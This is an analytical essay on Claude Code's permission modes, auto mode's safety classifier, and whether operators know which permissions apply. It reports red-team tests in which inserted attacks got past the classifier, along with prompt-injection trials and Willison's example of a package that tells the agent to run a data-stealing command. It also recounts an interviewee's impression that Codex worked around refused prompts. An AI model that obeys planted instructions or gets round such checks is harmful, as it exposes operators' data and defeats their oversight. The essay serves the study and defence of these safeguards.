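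The default in the `claude -p` row changed twice. On 29 September, Anthropic made these runs start in auto mode if they used a third-party provider or had telemetry turned off. It returned them to Manual in version 2.1.302, which, judging by its number, dates from October. If a nightly job on Amazon Bedrock tried to run `npm test` without an allow rule, Claude Code would have refused the command in early September, sent it to the classifier in early October, and refused it again after 2.1.302. A team that set up the job during the auto mode period would soon notice it failing, but one that relied on the refusals to limit an older job might never have learned that the refusals had stopped for a few weeks.

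### Changed behaviour under an unchanged name

An operator who checks the status bar every morning can still be wrong about what the mode allows. The words "auto mode on" have appeared there since the March preview, while Anthropic has kept changing the classifier's rules. Pushes, which send finished changes to the shared repository, are the clearest case:

| Push | Before 2.1.203 | 2.1.203 to 2.1.210 | 2.1.211 and later |
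| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| To a branch that Claude created | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Routine changes to the default branch | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| To a colleague's existing branch | Not allowed by default | Not allowed by default | Allowed |

"Allowed" here assumes that the content passes the classifier's other checks. The default branch is the project's main line of code, often called `main`.

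Suppose an operator tried auto mode in June and saw the classifier block a push to `main`. They reasonably concluded that auto mode protects the main branch, and from then on told the agent to finish its work but said nothing about pushes. With version 2.1.203 in July, that was no longer true. The status bar looked the same, and the operator could learn of the change from the agent's behaviour only by seeing a push go through.

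Version 2.1.211 also tightened the check for changes that would leak secrets when they run, such as an edit to an automated build that passes a password to a new destination. The previous check covered only the default branch, while the new one covers every branch. The update therefore gave the agent more freedom over where it could push but put tighter limits on what it could push.

Most of the documented changes to the classifier's rules have been restrictive. NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.183* lists new blocks on commands such as `git reset --hard`, which discards unsaved work, unless the operator asked to discard it. At least seven later versions added more blocks, up to 2.1.261 in September. Someone who knows auto mode only as it was in March will usually expect the agent to have more freedom than it has, and will find out when it refuses a command. Pushes to `main`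 are the exception that could cause harm, because there is no refusal to alert the operator to the change.

Other modes have changed in the same way. Anthropic (2026) announced in its notes for the first week of June that, from version 2.1.160, accept-edits mode prompts the operator before the agent writes to files that can run code, such as the scripts a terminal runs when it opens. The list of read-only commands that Manual mode runs without approval changes too. Since 5 October, `pyright`, a tool that checks Python code for errors, has needed approval. Operators notice such changes when they first see an unfamiliar prompt.

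Two changes from the autumn instead removed prompts. On 31 October, Claude Code stopped asking operators on Team and Enterprise accounts to approve settings from their employer's server, so these settings can now take effect without an approval dialog. Since a change on 9 November, tool calls made by mods, which are plugins that alter how Claude Code itself works, no longer raise a permission prompt, even if they match an operator's ask rule. Deny rules still apply. An ask rule for `git push *` previously seemed to guarantee a final check in every mode, but an operator who needs that check now has to know which mods are running.

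The classifier can also change without any update. According to the September documentation, it normally runs on Claude Sonnet 5, but Anthropic can select another model server-side. The same command could then get different verdicts on two consecutive days, even with the same version, mode and rules. Finding out how often this happens, and how much difference it makes, would require running a fixed set of commands repeatedly over several weeks.

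Some modes have changed names but not behaviour. NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.200* records that the mode called "default" became "Manual". In early December, the Visual Studio Code extension renamed "Edit automatically" to "Accept edits", according to Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Both new names are clearer, but an operator who relied on labels to tell whether behaviour had changed would have been wrong several times this year.

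That December release also fixed a bug in which a new session could start in an earlier permission mode after the operator had picked a different one in another tab. An operator who correctly remembered their latest choice could therefore still get the wrong mode.

OpenAI's Codex has had at least one comparable change, a new version of its Auto-review mode about a week before Anthropic's August announcement. Anthropic mentions the update because it had just published a comparison using the older version and thought the results might change. An operator who had assessed Auto-review in July would have had the same reason to reconsider. Claude Code's history can't show how often Cursor, Copilot or Gemini CLI change their defaults.

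### Whether the new default is safer

Anthropic compares auto mode with a typical user clicking through prompts, which is an easier standard than a careful reviewer. Users approve nearly every prompt, paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands that the classifier would have blocked, and serious unintended harm was more common in flagged sessions with manual approval. If people mostly approve by reflex, replacing them with an imperfect classifier can still be an improvement.

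Two outside organisations also tested auto mode. Apollo Research, an AI safety company in Britain, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. It showed Anthropic some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo then tried a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. In that set, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the original had missed, and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Across both sets, the share of attacks that got past the classifier fell from 12% to 7%. The rate in ordinary work is probably lower, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

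Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Auto-review mode.

This is good news about the Claude models, but it is little evidence of what auto mode adds. With permission checks bypassed, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, about two of 2,160 attempts succeeded, so auto mode had almost nothing left to prevent. The test also had no comparison group of people reviewing commands in Manual mode. It used Claude Code 2.1.205, before version 2.1.211 loosened the classifier's rules on pushes, and the looser rules were in place by the time auto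 mode became the default.

In a response on his blog on 8 August 2026, the programmer Simon Willison accepts the central argument. He thinks auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He also points out that the classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study, and he wants more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results.

Willison's example is a software package with instructions for the agent to run `uvx fetch-model-files .` before the tests. The command downloads and runs a second package, which steals whatever data it can reach. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could protect against this. The classifier blocks commands that download and execute code by default, so it might stop this one, but the command looks like ordinary test preparation. A person reviewing it in Manual mode might well approve it too.

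The example is therefore a better reason to stop relying on approvals of any kind than to go back to Manual. Willison similarly wants to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. A sandbox limits some of that access whether or not the operator knows which mode is on. On the evidence so far, auto mode is probably safer than Manual for someone who approves by reflex. The two modes haven't been compared for operators who read every command before a risky database change, and Anthropic still recommends personally reviewing high-stakes changes to production systems.

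### Whether operators know it applies

A safer default can still leave people with a false belief about when the agent will ask for approval. Suppose an operator asks the agent to "update the release notes and push when you're done", expecting a prompt before the push so that they can read the wording before their colleagues do. In auto mode, the classifier correctly allows the push, and the operator doesn't get to review the text first.

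This would not be a failure under any of the measures that Anthropic published in August, which concern dangerous commands, attacks and serious harm. Even a perfect classifier would have let the push through. Better classification can't replace the prompt here, because the operator wanted the prompt for a reason unrelated to safety. If the operator had known that auto mode was on, they could have written "show me the text before you push" or added an ask rule.

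Anthropic published the change a week ahead, built a notice into the product and shows the current mode in the status bar. Its August announcement includes no figures for how many people read the notice, or how many could say a month later which mode their sessions start in. Its advice on production systems depends on operators knowing their mode, because an operator who wrongly believes they are in Manual mode will think they are already following the advice.

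## Usage data and repository studies

Anthropic's August announcement reports how many operators have stored rules or turned prompts off, but not what operators know about their permissions. Other researchers have looked for permission settings in public code.

### Stored rules among Claude Code users

Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created an allow rule for shell commands as of June 2026. It also reports that 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

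Anthropic gives two more figures for especially broad rules: 5% allow any shell command, and "another 43%" have interpreter rules such as `Bash(python:*)`, which let the agent run any script in that language. The wording doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who had created a rule. The difference is large:

| If the percentages are of | Any shell command, share of all users | Interpreter rules, share of all users | Either, share of users with a rule |
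| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| All active users | 5% | 43% | 97% |
| Users with a rule | 2.5% | 21% | 48% |

So between about a quarter and a half of command-line users had a rule of the kind that auto mode suspends and Manual mode restores. Anthropic also says "that share" was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks, but again it's unclear which share it means. Growth has probably slowed since auto mode became the default, because people see fewer prompts that might lead them to add a rule, but the rules they already had are still in their files.

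The 62% figure doesn't show how many people have remembered approvals, because it combines clicking "don't ask again" with using bypass mode. The click leaves a lasting rule, while someone may have used bypass mode only once, inside a container. The rule it leaves is also an ordinary allow rule, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it distinguished those rules from manually created ones.

The 25% figure counts sessions, so a developer who opens twenty short sessions a day has twenty times the weight of one who opens a single long one. It also combines sessions in which the operator had just typed a launch flag with sessions that used a default saved in a settings file months earlier. Only operators relying on a saved default are at much risk of having an outdated belief about which permissions are in effect.

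People seem to give agents more freedom as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* covers an earlier Anthropic study in which new users automatically approved every action in about 20% of their sessions, and more experienced users did so more often. The most permissive users may therefore also have the oldest settings.

Some Codex users had similar rules, so the problem is evidently not limited to Claude Code. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a "sizable minority" of OpenAI's internal Codex users allowed every command beginning with `python`. One configuration file always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which starts another Codex agent with its approvals and sandbox turned off. OpenAI gives no percentage, and its employees are hardly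 typical users.

### What approval rates measure

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Anthropic interprets this to mean that people scrutinise plans more closely and often approve permission prompts by reflex.

That may be right, but the two rates would differ even among careful people. A plan contains many decisions an operator could object to, and rejecting it is a normal way to ask for changes. A command like `npm test` contains much less to object to. A high approval rate doesn't prove inattention either. Codex's automatic reviewer approves around 99% of the requests it assesses, and fatigue can't explain that rate. The controlled study with paid testers is better evidence of reflexive approval, because the researchers knew which command was dangerous.

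Approval rates also depend on which rules people have already saved. Suppose an operator gets 100 prompts, 80 for routine commands and 20 for unusual ones. They reject three of the unusual commands and approve everything else, so their approval rate is 97%. They then choose "don't ask again" for all the routine commands. If they treat the next 20 unusual commands the same way, their rate falls to 85%, although they are no more careful than before.

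Both rates measure how operators respond to prompts from the harness, not what they believe about their settings. In a permissive error, the operator expects a prompt and never gets one. Someone could read every prompt closely and still not know that a rule from March lets the agent push code. Similarly, a rejected plan doesn't show whether the operator knew which mode would apply after approval.

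When the classifier blocks an action, the denial could remind people that they are in auto mode. According to Anthropic, about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto since mid-May have included a denial, so people in the other 90% didn't get that reminder.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. It used only sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged for review and that came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data for training and analysis. A model then graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10.

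The first scale measured the severity of any harm. Overwriting a scratch file would score 0, deleting rows from a production database 7, and leaking a company's entire source code 10. The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained an action with a severity of 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

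These percentages don't measure the risk of an ordinary session, because the pipeline had already selected sessions that looked worrying. They also don't show which mode produces more harm overall. If each mode had 100,000 sessions and the pipeline flagged 1,000 from each, the percentages would give 63 harmful manual sessions and 24 harmful auto sessions. If it flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto sessions, they would give 63 and 72. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode, so readers can't do this calculation with the real numbers or judge how much of the gap might be chance.

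The comparison also can't isolate the effect of auto mode. The mode was still optional in May and June, and people who chose it may have had different jobs, projects and habits from those who didn't. Accounts that share their data may also differ from those that don't. The announcement doesn't report how often human reviewers agreed with the model's grades.

Anthropic also does not report whether harmful commands in manual sessions ran because the operator approved a prompt or because an old allow rule matched them. This gap matters more for hidden permissions. If most of the harm came through prompts, the result would support the case against reflexive approval. But if stored rules accounted for much of it, that would be some of the best available evidence that forgotten permissions cause damage. Anthropic could probably check this in the same session records.

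### Settings files in public repositories

Repository studies let outsiders examine the settings themselves. In *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, Madatha (2026) analysed 10,008 public GitHub repositories and found 6,145 agent configuration files in 846 of them. The sample included both popular and less popular projects, as measured by GitHub stars.

Of those files, 58% had only one commit, meaning nobody had recorded a change since adding them. This fits the idea that people set up an agent and then forget the settings, but the median file was only four months old. After adjusting for age, agent files still had fewer commits than other configuration files, though the difference was smaller. Their median was 0.4 commits a month, compared with 0.6 for GitHub Actions workflows, which automate jobs such as running tests.

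Only 31 of the 6,145 files, or 0.5%, declared explicit permissions, compared with 33% of the workflows. Madatha calls this result indicative because the program that searched for permissions was fragile, with six false matches out of 37. A bigger problem is that the 6,145 files include instruction files such as CLAUDE.md, where a permission rule would have no effect, so the 0.5% is not the share of settings files that contain rules. Madatha also left out files shorter than 100 bytes as empty stubs, which would exclude a local settings file containing only a saved approval for `npm test *`, since that file is about 60 bytes.

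Settings files are fairly uncommon in public projects. *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (Galster, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026) identifies 2,525 established repositories that used Claude Code, of which 415 (16.4%) contained a settings file for some coding agent. Across all tools, the dataset has 472 settings files or similar items and 9,470 instruction files. A settings file may contain no permission rules and only choose a model or define a hook. A related study of 2,853 repositories, *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Galster, Abubakar and colleagues, 2026), also counts settings files, but its detailed analysis covers instructions, skills and subagents, not permission rules.

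The security company UpGuard (2026) did look at the rules. It collected 18,470 copies of `settings.local.json`, the file where Claude Code saves "don't ask again" answers, that developers had committed to public GitHub repositories. These are some of the commands that the files allowed without a prompt:

| Command | What it does | Share of files |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| `find` | Searches for files and can run other commands on them | 29.0% |
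| `rm` | Deletes files | 22.2% |
| `curl` | Downloads or uploads data | 21.3% |
| `git push` | Publishes commits to a shared repository | 19.7% |
| `python` or `python3` | Runs Python scripts | 14.5% |
| `node` | Runs JavaScript | 14.4% |
| `bash` | Runs any shell command | 2.6% |

Only 1.1% of the files had any deny rule. This would be expected if most of the rules came from prompts, since Claude Code's prompts can save an approval but not a refusal. Some of these developers may have had deny rules in their user or project files, which UpGuard didn't collect. The figure for `find` probably overstates the danger in current versions, because a broad rule for it no longer covers some uses, such as deleting files.

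In a February press release, UpGuard (2026) claimed that one in five developers gives AI coding tools unrestricted access to their workstation, but the findings don't support this. UpGuard counted files, and one developer can have many. Permission to run `rm` is dangerous but isn't unrestricted access. Most importantly, Claude Code normally keeps this file out of version control, so developers who published it may be less careful than others or may have set up their projects differently.

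Local settings also reach the public through npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. Williams explains in *Claude Code can leak secrets in public npm packages* (2026) that a package can include the local settings file unless the developer excludes it. Researchers monitored about 46,500 packages and found the file in 428, according to Lakera's *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys*. In 33 cases it contained credentials, including an npm username, password and email address saved together in one allow rule.

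Those 33 files are better evidence than most usage data of what people didn't know. Hardly anyone would knowingly publish a password, so the files' owners had probably either forgotten what was in them or not realised that the package included them. The data can't show which, and only forgetting the contents would be a mistake about saved approvals.

### Limits written as instructions

Many studies of agent "configuration" examine instructions rather than permissions. In *Decoding the Configuration of AI Coding Agents*, Santos, Costa and colleagues (2025) analysed 328 instruction files from Claude Code projects and found that software architecture was the most common topic. They write that their example file "defines the bash commands Claude Code can execute", but the file only lists useful commands.

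In *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, Yan (2026) collected 481 public CLAUDE.md files, used a language model to identify 870 security rules in them, and asked whether Claude Code had a built-in control that could enforce each rule. Two security practitioners checked a sample. About 4% of the rules had a matching control under the strictest standard, which required the control to cover the whole rule. Under looser standards, up to 16% did.

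For example, a deny rule can enforce "Do not run rails credentials" by matching the command, but no permission rule can enforce "Never commit secrets or tokens", because that would require inspecting the content of the commit. The two instructions look equally firm in the file. Yan argues that a developer could believe both are in force because nothing indicates otherwise. Such a belief would have been false from the start rather than outdated. Yan studied the files but did not ask developers what they thought or check whether anyone had turned on the controls that did match.

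### The blind spot

Repository studies miss most remembered approvals because git normally ignores the file that holds them. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* that 20% of projects with agent instruction or configuration files keep all of them out of version control. The proportion should be much higher for local settings files. Robbes and colleagues add that developers may keep their configuration in a separate repository, and that commits rarely show how closely anyone supervised the agent.

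Someone who clones a repository can't work out the operator's effective permissions, even if the repository contains both the project file and the local file, because it lacks the operator's user file, any managed policy and the built-in default.

Anthropic's telemetry covers permission rules that aren't in public repositories, but it presumably misses people who have turned off usage reporting. It also can't show whether an operator relies on an old `Bash(python*)` rule every day or has forgotten it.

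Anthropic could look for clues in how long rules go unused before they match again, or in how often operators stop a command that a stored rule has just allowed and then delete the rule. The second measure would detect some operators who discover a mistake, but it would miss those who never notice that the command ran, because they would take no action that telemetry could record.

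## Experiments on what operators notice

Telemetry of an agent's actions doesn't show what its operator expected, but researchers can study expectations by changing what appears on the screen and watching how operators respond, or by asking them directly. Anthropic took the first approach to test how well people review permission prompts.

### One dangerous command among many prompts

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment, not on their own projects. They knew it was an evaluation but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage.

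The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
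| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Both the tester and the classifier let 110 of the commands through. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so people didn't easily spot the classifier's mistakes. Adding these testers as second reviewers would have raised the number of blocked commands only from 937 to 943. People might do better as second reviewers, though, if the classifier left them only a few prompts a day.

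Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. A likely reason is that people stop reading prompts after approving dozens of harmless ones. However, each session contained only one dangerous prompt, so the figures compare different testers rather than the same tester early and late in a session. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the dangerous prompt's position at random. If the vendor didn't, differences in the tasks or in the people who reached 50 prompts could explain some of the drop.

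The testers also had nothing of their own to lose, so some may have read the command and approved it because they thought nothing in a test environment mattered. But people are usually more careful when they know they are in an evaluation. A reviewer who refused every command would have scored 100%, and Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier refused harmless commands in this experiment.

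Another experiment suggests that the 13.6% depends heavily on the conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 Americans from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action refused about 60% of those seven.

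People refused these actions far more often than a dangerous shell command, even though the actions were much milder. There were only 18 prompts, all in plain language, and more than a third deserved a refusal. Anthropic's testers had to catch one bad command without knowing it was there, possibly after dozens of good ones. Coding is more like Anthropic's test, so that result is the better guide to how operators review commands.

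Neither experiment tested what people know about stored settings, because every tester in Anthropic's study saw the dangerous command in a prompt, whereas a forgotten allow rule lets a command run without one. To test that knowledge, Anthropic would have had to remove a prompt that testers expected and ask them afterwards whether they had noticed.

People who miss a dangerous prompt might still notice when a prompt doesn't appear. Someone who presses Enter every few seconds might quickly notice if all the prompts stopped, but they would be much less likely to notice if a single saved rule stopped the prompts for only one command.

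### What coding-agent users say they understand

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have checked what operators say their coding agent is allowed to do against its actual settings. Several related studies measure one or the other, but not both.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. In the survey, 73.0% believed they fully understood how their agent behaved, 24.3% claimed partial understanding and 0.9% none. The interviewees were less confident. Almost half described their understanding as partial or absent, and one said they understood "only observable things". The results may differ partly because survey respondents picked an answer from a list, while interviewers could ask what an answer meant. The study didn't test either group's understanding, and Salerno and colleagues warn that people usually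 overestimate their own.

Eight of the 115 respondents said they had never noticed an agent asking for permission. Some may use tools that rarely ask, and others may have started in a permissive mode and stayed there. Salerno and colleagues didn't inspect anyone's settings, so the survey can't distinguish either group from people who approve prompts and forget them.

One interviewee did notice missing prompts. They were using Codex to debug, in a mode meant to require their approval, and had turned down a number of its requests. Eventually the prompts ceased, although Codex carried on with the task. The interviewee concluded that it had found a way around the refusals, which they called "pretty bizarre". Salerno and colleagues point out that the agent may have found a permitted way to finish the task. A saved approval could also have stopped the prompts. The interviewee couldn't tell why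 the prompts had stopped, so an operator who notices a change may still misunderstand it.

*Configurable AI Coding Assistants* (2026) surveyed 56 developers about 33 ways of configuring an assistant, only some of them related to permissions. In 35.6% of the 1,848 ratings, the developer believed that their current tools offered the control. The survey did not check these answers against the tools, so it doesn't show how well developers knew them. The tools may have offered some of the other controls without the developers knowing.

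Michael and Roesner (2026) tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026 for *How Agents Ask for Permission*. They found that once a user had given Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, permission to read or delete files in a folder, the user couldn't revoke it. They argue that commercial agents reduce users' actual control while keeping the "*appearance* of control". Their inspection of the products can't show whether users are taken in by that appearance.

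Another 35 people in Yan's experiment wrote standing rules before the simulated day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that the assistant asked about. They blocked about 40% of all unrequested actions, compared with about 60% for people who decided on each action individually, yet both groups reported a similarly high level of control.

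Five of the 18 actions fell outside all four categories, so they ran automatically whatever rules a participant wrote. Yan asked participants to rate their understanding but not to predict which actions would run. If many had expected a prompt before those five actions, the ratings would not have shown it. Operators who are professional programmers may understand rules better than these participants did, but there is no reason to think their feeling of control reflects what they know any more accurately.

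Public bug reports can show both what the user expected and what the agent did. In *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, Yan (2026) reconstructed 30 incidents that users of Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI had reported on GitHub. In 17, the control existed but the user couldn't see what it covered or which part of the agent enforced it. For example, a "demo mode" meant for screen sharing switched off one user's hooks and project-level permissions for three days, and the built-in diagnostic check found nothing wrong. Only three incidents involved an enforced control that the user had understood correctly but that failed.

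No one reported noticing a problem before the action began. Nine people noticed during the action, five afterwards but before it had further effects, and sixteen only after damage had occurred. This is partly because Yan only included incidents that involved an action or a change of control with real consequences, so someone who spotted a wrong setting in time would have had little to report. People who never noticed wouldn't have filed a report either. Yan coded all the incidents alone and presents the counts as a description of these cases, not as rates, so they show that some operators hold mistaken beliefs about permissions but not how many.

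### Expected and actual settings on Facebook

Lowens, Scarnecchia and colleagues (2025), in *Misalignments and Demographic Differences in Expected and Actual Privacy Settings on Facebook*, used a survey and a custom browser extension to compare what 195 Facebook users expected their privacy settings to be with the actual settings in their accounts. An equivalent comparison is missing for coding agents.

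*Analyzing Facebook Privacy Settings* (Liu, Gummadi and colleagues, 2011) reports that Facebook had over 100 settings and made content open to everyone by default. Someone who never changed the settings still had a complete set of permissions, chosen by the company. The same is true of an operator who has never picked a mode for a coding agent.

The method applies to coding agents better than any particular error rate would. A privacy setting has a handful of possible values, and the user can look it up on a page. Whether a coding agent may run `git push` depends on the mode, rules from up to five layers, and how the model writes the command. Operators therefore have more ways to be wrong, but they also get more feedback. An operator may see dozens of commands run in a day, while a Facebook user rarely learns who has looked at a photo.

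A browser extension can read a privacy setting directly, but a copy of someone's settings files doesn't show their effective permissions. In one of Yan's incidents, a Gemini CLI user wrote 14 rules against deleting branches and other dangerous commands, and checked that the program listed them all as active. The agent then deleted a branch twice, because the program had loaded the rules but didn't enforce them for shell commands. A study that compared this user's answers with the listed rules would have marked the answers correct.

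In *Privacy Settings in Online Social Networks*, Netter, Riesner and colleagues distinguish what users prefer, what they believe their settings are, and what the settings actually are. A coding agent's operator may want a prompt before every push but have a rule that removes it. Some operators in this position may wrongly believe they will be prompted, while others may know about the rule but not have got round to deleting it. Preferences don't reliably predict behaviour either. When Yan's participants got prompts for unrequested actions of a kind they had earlier said the assistant should "never" take, they approved 24 of 56.

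Reading the settings may not be enough, and research on access control, the rules about who may read or change a file, helps explain why. Reeder, Bauer and colleagues (2008) argue in *Expandable grids for visualizing and authoring computer security policies* that people struggle when a program displays a policy as a list of rules, because the list doesn't show how the rules interact. A Claude Code settings file is such a list. Someone can understand each entry and still not realise that an ask rule in another file overrides two of them. Experimenters should therefore test operators' knowledge by asking about commands, not the wording of rules.

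### Measuring awareness in automated cars

Driving researchers have tried for years to measure whether people know what mode a car is in, but they still have no standard way to do it, according to *Raising Awareness for Confusion* (Plum and Shi, 2025). Researchers often infer what drivers believe from what they do, and Plum and Shi think this inference is weak.

Plum and Shi give the example of a driver who texts while using a system that helps with steering and speed but still requires full attention. The driver may wrongly believe that the car is driving itself, or may know which mode is on and text anyway. A confused driver can also do the right thing by luck or because the car's display prompted them. Plum and Shi trace the paths from a driver's knowledge to good or bad behaviour, and in only one of them does the driver behave suitably because they understand the system correctly.

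The same ambiguity applies when an operator types "push when you're done" and leaves the desk. They may expect a prompt before the push, or they may know that auto mode is on and be happy with that. The logs would look identical in both cases. Plum and Shi recommend combining several measures to rule out alternative explanations.

They also describe two kinds of awareness: knowing what each mode does (Type 1) and knowing which mode is active (Type 2). Someone who has never learned what auto mode permits lacks Type 1, and someone who hasn't noticed an update lacks Type 2. An operator with both can still be wrong about whether the agent may run `npm test` without asking, because a remembered approval changes what the agent may do without changing the mode. Questions adapted from driving studies would not detect this error.

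The usual ways of measuring what operators notice also have limits. *Mode Awareness Interfaces in Automated Vehicles, Robotics, and Aviation* (Dönmez Özkan, Mirnig and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 103 publications and found that researchers mostly used eye-tracking, questionnaires, interviews and performance measures. Eye-tracking could show whether an operator looked at Claude Code's notice about the new default, but it would be little use for a stored rule, which does not appear on the screen.

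Most of the studies took place in simulators or laboratories. Dönmez Özkan and colleagues found only one long-term study of people in their normal surroundings, which followed Tesla drivers for six months. An hour in a simulator is long enough to study a driver who misses a mode change. The long-term study is a more useful model for coding agents because an operator may gradually forget a rule over several months.

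*A Hidden Markov Framework to Capture Human–Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles* offers a way to score the results by pairing each actual mode with each mode the driver might believe is active. In a "miss", the driver is under-prepared because they think the automation is handling something it isn't. In a "false alarm", the driver thinks they need to act when they don't. For a coding agent, a permissive error is closest to a miss, because the operator relies on a permission prompt that won't appear.

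The framework also assigns a probability to each belief. If *b*(*i*, *k*) is the probability that someone in mode *i* believes they are in mode *k*, then the probabilities for each *i* add up to 1. This simple form doesn't suit stale beliefs because it makes belief depend only on the current mode. Suppose 95% of the operators who chose auto mode know that it is on, but only 60% of those switched to it by an update know. If the two groups are the same size, the average is 77.5%, which is inaccurate for both groups.

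The framework's Tesla example divides a single mode, adaptive cruise control, into several states according to what the driver was trying to do when the car entered that mode. Researchers could likewise treat "auto, chosen by the operator" and "auto, set by an update" as separate states and measure what operators believe in each, even though the harness behaves the same way in both.

### A direct test

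Researchers could test operators' knowledge by asking them to predict what the harness will do. They would recruit people who already use Claude Code and give them a prepared project in a disposable environment. Claude Code would start in Manual mode with an ordinary mix of settings files, including a personal allow rule for `git push origin docs` that a project ask rule overrides. Each person would explore the project and do some routine work.

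Participants would then see ten commands and choose what would happen if the agent requested each one: it runs without a prompt, it causes a prompt, the harness refuses it, the classifier decides, or "I don't know". The researchers would submit the same commands to the harness, with harmless substitutes for anything destructive, and record its decisions. They would grade the answers against those decisions instead of the settings files, to avoid the mistake that the Gemini CLI incident would have caused.

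Two weeks later, the participants would return to the same project and predict again. Four groups would each have one change to their permissions, and a fifth group would have none:

| Source | Change between the two sets of predictions | Command affected | Before | After |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Settings file | A colleague's commit deletes the project's ask rule for pushes | `git push origin docs` | Prompt | Runs |
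| Remembered approval | The participant answers "don't ask again" during a busy task at the end of the first session | `npm run lint` | Prompt | Runs |
| Managed policy | An administrator adds an allow rule for installing packages | `npm install` | Prompt | Runs |
| Built-in default | An update changes the starting mode from Manual to auto | `npm test` | Prompt | Classifier decides |

Each group needs its own change because the last one affects many commands at once and would obscure the effects of the others. The remembered approval is the only change that participants make themselves, and they may forget it. The researchers should tell everyone in that group to choose "don't ask again", because people who choose it on their own may be less careful. Only half of the default group should see the notice that Claude Code normally displays, so that the researchers can measure how much it helps.

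Someone has a stale belief if they correctly predict the harness's decision on the affected command at first, then give the same answer after that decision has changed. Suppose that 80 of the 100 people in the settings-file group correctly predict a prompt for the push at first, and 60 of those 80 predict it again after the ask rule is gone. The rate of stale beliefs is 60 out of 80, or 75%. The researchers would separately count the 20 people who were wrong or unsure at first. The group with no change would show how much people's answers vary when the harness's decision stays the same.

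A participant who says "I don't know" when asked about a remembered approval has forgotten it, whereas one who confidently expects a prompt holds a false belief. If most participants said "I don't know", forgetting would be common but false belief would not.

The first set of questions could bias answers to the second by making people think about permissions. To reduce this effect, the researchers could mix the ten commands with other questions about the project and have some participants skip the first set. If those who skipped it made more errors at the second session, the first set had probably made the others more alert.

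Plum and Shi's advice to combine measures is easy to follow here. At the second session, before making any predictions, participants would write an instruction asking the agent to update some documentation and push it. The researchers would hold the instruction back until the participant had answered the questions. A participant who expects a permission prompt and doesn't ask to see the text first is probably relying on that prompt, whereas one who writes the same instruction knowing that the push will run without a prompt has accepted that.

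The researchers would need about 93 people per group who had answered correctly at first to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a stale-belief rate of 30% in one group from 50% in another, at the usual 5% significance level. Five such groups would total about 465 people, fewer than half the number that Anthropic hired. Splitting the default group to test the notice would require more people.

Two weeks is still much shorter than the months over which real rules accumulate, and a prepared project isn't the operator's own. A second study could use people's real settings, as Lowens and colleagues did. Volunteers would predict the harness's decisions for ten commands from their own recent work, and the researchers would replay those commands in an isolated copy of each setup, including any managed policy. This study couldn't show what caused an error, because the researchers wouldn't control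 the changes. But it would give the first estimate of how often operators are wrong about the permissions they work with. The controlled experiment would show which kinds of change they fail to notice.

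## What operators can see, and tests of remedies

Claude Code has several displays that show operators what the agent may do. None of them shows whether a particular command would cause a permission prompt now, and why, which is what an operator is most likely to want to know.

### What the displays show

| Display in Claude Code | What it shows | What it leaves out |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Status bar | The current mode | Stored rules |
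| `/permissions` | Every permission rule and the file it came from | Built-in checks, and which rule would decide a given command |
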